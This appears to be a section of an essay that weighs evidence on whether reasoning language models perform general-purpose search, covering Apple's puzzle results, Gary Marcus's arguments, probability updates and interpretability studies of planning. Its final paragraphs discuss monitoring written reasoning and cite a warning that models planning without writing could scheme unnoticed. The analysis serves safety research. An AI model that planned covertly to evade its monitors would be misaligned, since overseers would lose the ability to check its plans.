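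A weakness of this defense is that it assumes the model is penalized for using more tokens. Apple's prompt set no penalty for long answers, and DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero did not depend on length. Without such a penalty, a solver should continue as long as it has any chance of success. To give up sooner, it would have to have learned indirectly that long attempts rarely succeed.

The defense also works only where the chances of success are poor. A complete search of River Crossing with three pairs fits into the budget many times over and is certain to succeed if the solver makes no mistakes. A solver that gave up early there would be misjudging either the puzzle or its own reliability.

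Some of the models' behavior also looks more like poor search than a decision to stop. Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude failed, it often fixed on an early wrong answer and wasted the rest of its thinking on it. A competent searcher drops a candidate once it fails the test, and a solver that stops for good reasons has no need to keep working on a bad answer. This is stronger evidence of poor search than the falling average, because neither a small budget nor a sensible stopping rule would produce it.

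### No benefit from a supplied algorithm

If a solver fails because searching takes too many tokens, it should improve when given the solution method. For the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the recursive method replaces a search through 6,561 positions with a list of 255 moves. At ten tokens per move, that list takes 2,550 tokens, compared with 131,220 for the search, and fewer than searching the six-disk puzzle would take. The models Apple tested did not improve when given the method, so they can't have been enumerating positions and failing only because they ran out of tokens.

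Being given the recursion would also not help a searcher that already knew it, or one that made too many slips to follow it. Either searcher could have or lack general-purpose search. For Tower of Hanoi, then, the lack of improvement rules out one kind of limited searcher but does not settle whether reasoning models have general-purpose search.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to address the problem of prior knowledge by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions. They reasoned that if memorized knowledge explained the Hanoi result, supplying an algorithm should clearly help here, but it didn't. However, the algorithm they supplied was itself a backtracking search, which would give a general searcher nothing new. If that searcher's weakness was bookkeeping, it would have failed at the same point with or without the instructions.

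A better test would give the models a strategy that requires no search. Such a strategy exists for Checker Jumping, and o4-mini carried out far longer solutions when given it. If the models Apple tested also succeeded with the strategy but failed with the search program, that would show that their weakness is in the search.

### Jagged performance

A model's performance is jagged when it succeeds at some tasks but fails at others that look no harder. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs. The river crossing should be easier for an exhaustive search, because it has at most 128 positions and the five-disk Tower of Hanoi has 243.

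Apple's researchers suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle. Familiarity would then explain why some puzzles were harder for the models than others, even if the models did no search.

But a searcher that relies on heuristics could produce the same order. Means-ends analysis leads straight to the solution of Tower of Hanoi but goes wrong at the sixth crossing in the river-crossing puzzle. Heuristics are specialized, so any system that depends on them will be better at some puzzles than at others, and its strengths may not match ours. People's abilities are uneven too, and a strong chess player may be bad at planning a dinner.

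How hard a problem looks to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Shojaee and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 set was easier, but the models did worse on it. The researchers suspect that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data.

Jaggedness alone is therefore compatible with general-purpose search. The failures that count against it are on puzzles small enough to search completely, because a general searcher doesn't need a good heuristic for those. If its first idea fails, it can work through the remaining positions, and for three pairs there are at most 44. The models Apple tested had room to do this many times and still failed, so either they did not fall back on a systematic search or they could not apply the rules reliably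 enough to complete one.

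## Whether failure shows that search is absent

Premise 4 is false as a general rule, so the argument can't prove that the models lack general-purpose search. The collapse could still make that conclusion more likely. How much more likely depends on how often a system that can search would fail in the same way.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a student who cheats can pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely behavior meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.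 They complain that researchers tend to apply the distinction only to language models' successes, and treat failures as showing a lack of competence.

They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. The first is a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model that answers badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical may still assign the grammatical one a higher probability. The second is too little computation, as when a student can solve a problem on paper but not in their head. The third is interference between mechanisms. For example, small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) had already formed a general method while memorized answers were still lowering their scores on new sums.

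A model that can search could still fail Apple's puzzles. Writing out 255 moves in a fixed format is a demand beyond finding the solution, the model may stop thinking before it has done enough computation, and it may repeat a memorized sequence instead of a plan it would otherwise have worked out.

This list could excuse any failure, which would make it impossible to test whether a model can search. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a cause of failure is separate from a competence if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. By this standard, miscopying a move into the final list of moves doesn't count against a model's ability to search, but forgetting an unexplored branch does, because a search succeeds by keeping track of branches. DeepSeek's R1 showed a defect in its searching when it treated a variable in a logic problem as still set after unsetting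 it, even though the mistake looked like a slip.

A success is also stronger evidence about ability than a failure. Running a mile in four minutes shows that a person can do it, but a failed attempt may only mean that they had a cold. Similarly, a model that solves a puzzle it could neither have memorized nor guessed must have found the solution, but a failure can have many causes. Establishing general-purpose search still requires successes on a wide range of problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence.

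### How much a collapse should change our minds

Suppose we consider only two possibilities, that the models have no general-purpose search or that they have a limited form of it, and we start with even odds. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimates from data. Models without general-purpose search would collapse on Apple's puzzles with probability 0.95, and models with a limited form of it would collapse with probability 0.8. After we observe the collapse, the probability that search is absent is

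(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54

The collapse reported in Apple's paper raises the probability that the models lack general-purpose search from 50% to only 54%, because we would have expected a collapse either way. Two people who disagree would still disagree after updating correctly on it, since someone who started at 20% would move to 23% and someone who started at 80% would move to 83%.

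Other observations would change the odds much more:

| Observation | Probability if search is absent | Probability if it is limited | Probability of absence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse on Apple's puzzles | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| No collapse on them | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Failure on a small, unfamiliar puzzle | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Success on that puzzle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |

Failure on a small, unfamiliar puzzle is evidence that a model lacks general-purpose search, because even a limited searcher should usually succeed when it has room to search every position. If the model also failed on an unrelated kind of puzzle, and the two results were independent, the probability that it lacks general-purpose search would rise to 95%.

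Further failures on larger versions of the same puzzle add little to the evidence from the first failure. A model that fails Tower of Hanoi with eight disks will almost certainly fail with nine and ten, whatever the cause.

The 20% in the second row is too low for Tower of Hanoi, which a model could solve from memory without any search. If memory makes success equally likely with and without search, neither success nor failure is evidence about whether the model searches. River Crossing with three pairs deserves more weight because it has at most 44 legal positions. If a model with limited search would fail it half the time, and a model without search would fail it 95% of the time, failure raises the probability that search is absent from 50% to 66%, which is still far from proof.

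### Marcus's case

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion from the collapse. He presented the collapse as new support for his argument, which he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and thought that a model unable to do the same had little chance of leading to artificial general intelligence.

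He also quoted Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on Apple's paper, on the models' failure even when given the algorithm. Judging by what the models wrote, Mirzadeh said, "their process is not logical and intelligent". That claim goes beyond the models' scores to how they work. But slips in execution could explain this failure too, and mistakes in the text don't show whether the models lacked a method or used one carelessly.

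Marcus acknowledged that the argument has a weakness, since many people also fail with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. That is a sensible requirement for a product, but it doesn't show whether the models can search, because people have general-purpose search without being this reliable.

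Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, responded to the objections he had seen:

| Objection | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|
| People also struggle with such problems | Machines should do better than people |
| The answers exceed the output limit | The models already failed at eight disks, well within it |
| An intern wrote the paper | She shared the lead, four of the six authors have PhDs, and only the quality of the work matters |
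| Bigger models might do better | Perhaps, but nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem |
| The models can solve the puzzles with code | That supports combining networks with symbolic programs |
| The paper has only four puzzles | They agree with dozens of earlier papers |
| The result is old news | Then why expect these models to lead to AGI? |

He is right about the output limit and the intern, and his answer about bigger models is also good for anyone who wants to rely on them. A model that succeeds with six disks seems to have mastered the puzzle, and users discover that it hasn't only by testing larger ones. Users also can't tell from outside whether a newer model succeeds because it is better in general or because its developers trained it on that problem.

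The appeal to dozens of earlier papers is weaker evidence about search, because results count as separate evidence only if they don't share an explanation. Marcus's latest example was a study from Tal Linzen's group at New York University, in which accuracy on a language problem dropped quickly as the grammars and strings grew. If errors in long procedures explain both that drop and the one on Tower of Hanoi, the two results together provide little more evidence about search than either does alone.

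In answering the point about code, Marcus wrote that Apple wanted to see how the models explore possible solutions "via reasoning and backtracking" without help, which is close to the question of search. But he concludes that the models are unreliable, and he could be right about that even if they have general-purpose search, since a model can search unreliably.

His argument is also strongest if a model must either have learned a general method or be repeating what it has seen. Anyone who solves problems with limited time relies heavily on habits that worked on earlier problems. Most people asked to list 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would rather write a program. It is more useful to ask how far a solver's habits carry over to problems unlike those it learned from.

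### Three hypotheses

At least three accounts of the models fit the collapse:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No general search | Success depends on resemblance to problems in the training data | Success on many kinds of new problem |
| Weak search | Some success on new problems, declining as the search gets larger or the format less familiar | Failure on nearly all new problems, even tiny ones |
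| Search only in text or tools | Problems that need planning become unsolvable when the model has to answer at once | Deep planning without written steps |

The last two are compatible, because a model might search only in its written reasoning and do it badly. "Weak" can mean that a procedure covers a narrow range of problems, or that it covers a wide range with many mistakes.

Apple's scores can't distinguish between the hypotheses. A model with no general search would fail on large puzzles because it had memorized only small ones. A model with weak search would fail because it made mistakes, and a model that searches only in text would fail because it stopped writing too soon. Evidence that can distinguish between these hypotheses comes from problems that isolate one part of planning and from studies of the networks' internals.

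### Separating the parts of planning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities behind models' uneven scores. They used 1,040 questions about planning problems, none of which had a list of hundreds of moves as its answer. Some questions ask about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what changes after an action. Others ask about the whole state space, such as whether a situation can ever arise or which conditions every successful plan must pass through.

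The statistical model that best balanced fit against simplicity had two abilities. A model with ability θ₁ on one and θ₂ on the other answers a question correctly with probability

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one term and a 20% chance on the other succeeds 19% of the time, and perfecting its strong side would raise this only to 20%.

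Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers single steps, and the second structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable across the state space. Operational reasoning improved greatly with model size and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly improved with either. When asked to produce an action that could never become possible, the models were right only about 3% of the time. When asked whether a given action could ever become possible, they were right 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

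This failure is better evidence about search than the Hanoi collapse, because the answers are short and the questions concern what a search would find. The researchers also tested whether the models failed only because they had nowhere to keep records. They gave models an agent program with separate files for positions still to explore, positions visited, dead ends and candidate answers. Seven of the eight models that could use it did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning. A place to keep records evidently wasn't enough, but the models still had to maintain the files correctly, and the researchers suspect that this was itself a burden.

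Supplying the results of the search did help. On questions about which situations are reachable, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% with written reasoning and 70% when the prompt contained a complete list of reachable positions. When the model wrote its own program to produce such a list, its score dropped to 35%, mostly because it made mistakes translating the problem into code. Across all 1,040 questions, it produced a correct list for 325 and answered all of those correctly. The search itself worked, but by Wentworth's definition, translating the problem is also part of what a general searcher has to do.

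The results are consistent with these models having either no general search or a very weak form of it. The models all have publicly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models may differ.

### Search in networks that play games

Researchers can also look for search directly. They can train a probe, a small program that reads a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity, but a probe shows only that the information is there. Researchers can test whether the network uses it with an intervention, which means changing or removing part of that activity and seeing whether the output changes.

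In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They chose positions with a single best line of play that were hard to judge without looking ahead. A probe predicted the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. Activity at the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose, and parts of the network carried information between those squares and the squares of earlier moves.

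In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and signs that it considers several alternative lines. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had not built in a planning procedure. The researchers found plans in its internal activity, watched them form, and changed its behavior by altering them. The plans emerged during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation. The agent's planning resembled a search that runs forward from the start and backward from the goal in parallel.

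These networks show that training can produce search without anyone programming it in. But each handles only one game, much as A* on a road map only finds routes, so they don't demonstrate general-purpose search.

Failure is weak evidence that a network didn't search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on chess puzzles whose solutions the network loses, to determine whether look-ahead failed or worked normally and was overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override the look-ahead. Someone who saw only the network's wrong moves might conclude that it hadn't looked ahead.

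### Planning a few words ahead

Language models also prepare for words they haven't written yet. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before writing the next line, which ended in "rabbit", the model had an internal representation of that word. When the researchers altered this representation, the model wrote a different line that led up to a different word.

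Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this result to set a standard for planning inside a network. The network must have a representation of a future word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested open models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Models with fewer than two billion parameters always wrote "a", and only those with 14 billion or more were consistently right. Suppressing the features that represent "accountant" made the models worse at writing "an", and amplifying them made failing models better. With couplets, however, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

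*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can easily mislead by finding information that a model doesn't use. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a run that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines followed the substituted rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in the other models, because they took the rhyme from the earlier rhyming word when they needed it.

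The same doubt applies to a finding by Huang and colleagues. Their probes judged candidate answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models themselves. This suggests that the models contain information about correctness that their own judgments don't reflect. But the probes may have detected information that the models don't use in their reasoning.

Preparing a rhyme also requires much less than general-purpose search. A model can settle on "rabbit" and write toward it without comparing plans, backtracking or solving a subproblem. These studies show that a network can represent a goal and work toward it over a few words, but not that it can find a way to a goal when most ways fail.

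### Planning without written steps

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far a language model can plan without writing anything down. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a center. The model receives the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first step from the center toward that end point. All the branches look alike near the center, so the model has to trace the right branch along its whole length.

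A small transformer trained from scratch could do this for branches three steps long. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven steps. These figures are generous, because a model counts as reaching a length if it does detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches.

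Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the steps solved graphs with 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 rounds of training. We would expect this gap between seven steps and at least 20 if the models do most of their planning in text.

The task is also easier than most searches. Working backward from the target requires no choices, because only one connection leads further back at each step. If a network can follow a single path for only seven steps, it is unlikely to solve in a single pass a puzzle like River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings with several choices along the way.

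The limit doesn't seem to come from the transformer design. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long problems, learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead without writing out the steps. They also found that models trained only on six-step problems never did better than guessing, while some models trained on shorter problems could later handle up to eight steps. The models could carry out a longer plan but couldn't discover the method for it from long problems alone. Different training could therefore produce deeper planning inside the network.

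### Whether the written reasoning does the work

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* gives reasons to doubt that reasoning models search in the text they write. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that written reasoning improves results but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. In one study of open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had little effect on the answer. In another, rows of dots could replace readable reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group found that replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal task.

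A model could be searching in its text even if some of the steps it writes can be removed. Most of what a searcher writes concerns options that fail, and deleting a dead end afterward needn't change the answer. The results with dots and irrelevant text are harder to reconcile with search in text. They suggest that on some tasks the model benefits from the extra computation that comes with each token, regardless of the token's content.

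This can't be true of every task. A model that can trace 20 steps when it writes them down, but only a few when it doesn't, is presumably using what it wrote. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task can't be done without it. The content of the text probably matters much more on problems that need many dependent steps than on others.

Kambhampati explains the models' successes differently. His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the text a model writes makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. He thinks the models have probably not learned the underlying algorithm in most cases, and that Apple's experiments showed how far they can follow steps like those in their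 training.

This position is the closest of those described here to the hypothesis that the models have no general search. It concerns what the models do when they succeed as well as when they fail, whereas Marcus's argument concerns reliability. Kambhampati considers the question open.

The hypothesis does not easily explain success on unfamiliar problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as conventional planners on new tasks with disguised names, and GPT-6 Astra did well in private games whose rules it had to discover. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. Kambhampati can answer that the models combine retrieved pieces into something new. But if this works across many kinds of unfamiliar problem, it meets Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search, even if the pieces come from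 memory. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying that a model has an ability only because it works differently from a person.

### Models from early 2025 and later ones

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The essay gives no measurements to support this, and OpenAI sells the models. But all the researchers it quotes, including the critics, accept that negative findings may not apply to the newest systems.

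A result from five models extends to later ones only if they share the cause of the failure. Later transformers should also fail if the transformer design was the cause, but a change in training could fix the problem if the cause was too little practice with long, repetitive answers. GPT-5 Pro still failed a larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle. However, later models did far better on ARC-AGI-3's games than those available in March 2026, so development removed much of what limited the earlier models.

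Even if a model from September 2026 can search, that also doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. A claim that "reasoning models" have or lack general-purpose search therefore needs a date and a model name.

### What each hypothesis means for general optimizers

Some people argue that any sufficiently capable AI system must be a general optimizer, one that searches across many kinds of problem for whatever best achieves an objective. The three hypotheses have different consequences for this claim, but none of them determines what objectives a system has.

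Being able to search is separate from having goals. A route planner can find a route to any address, but it has no destination until someone types one in. Wentworth's general-purpose search also takes its goal as an input. The models in Apple's study got their goals from the prompt, so neither their successes nor their failures are evidence about whether they have goals of their own. A system can also push steadily toward one outcome without searching, as a thermostat does. The worry that Hubinger and colleagues described requires both a learned search and an objective that training has built into it.

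If the models have no general search, then systems without it have won gold medals in mathematics and solved an open research problem, which would refute the claim that this level of capability requires a general optimizer. Defenders of the claim could reply that search becomes necessary only at some higher level, but they would have to say where that level is and why learned habits couldn't reach it. A system without general search could still pursue harmful goals, but it would be worse at planning for situations unlike those in its training.

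If the models search weakly, they fit the expectation that training tends to produce general-purpose search, but not the stronger claim that capable AI must have it. Weak search could also become strong suddenly, because a small drop in the error rate per step lets a model search much further. A forecast based on how badly current models search could therefore become outdated after a modest improvement in how well they keep track of their steps.

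If reasoning models search only in text or with tools, the general optimizer is the whole system, not just the network. People might then be able to read a plan before the system acts on it, and they could limit its search by restricting its tools or the length of its reasoning. Xu and colleagues take models' limited ability to plan without writing as support for this kind of monitoring. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing could scheme without its monitors noticing. Whether monitoring works depends on how far ahead a network can plan in a single pass and on whether the text reflects that planning, and different training could change both.
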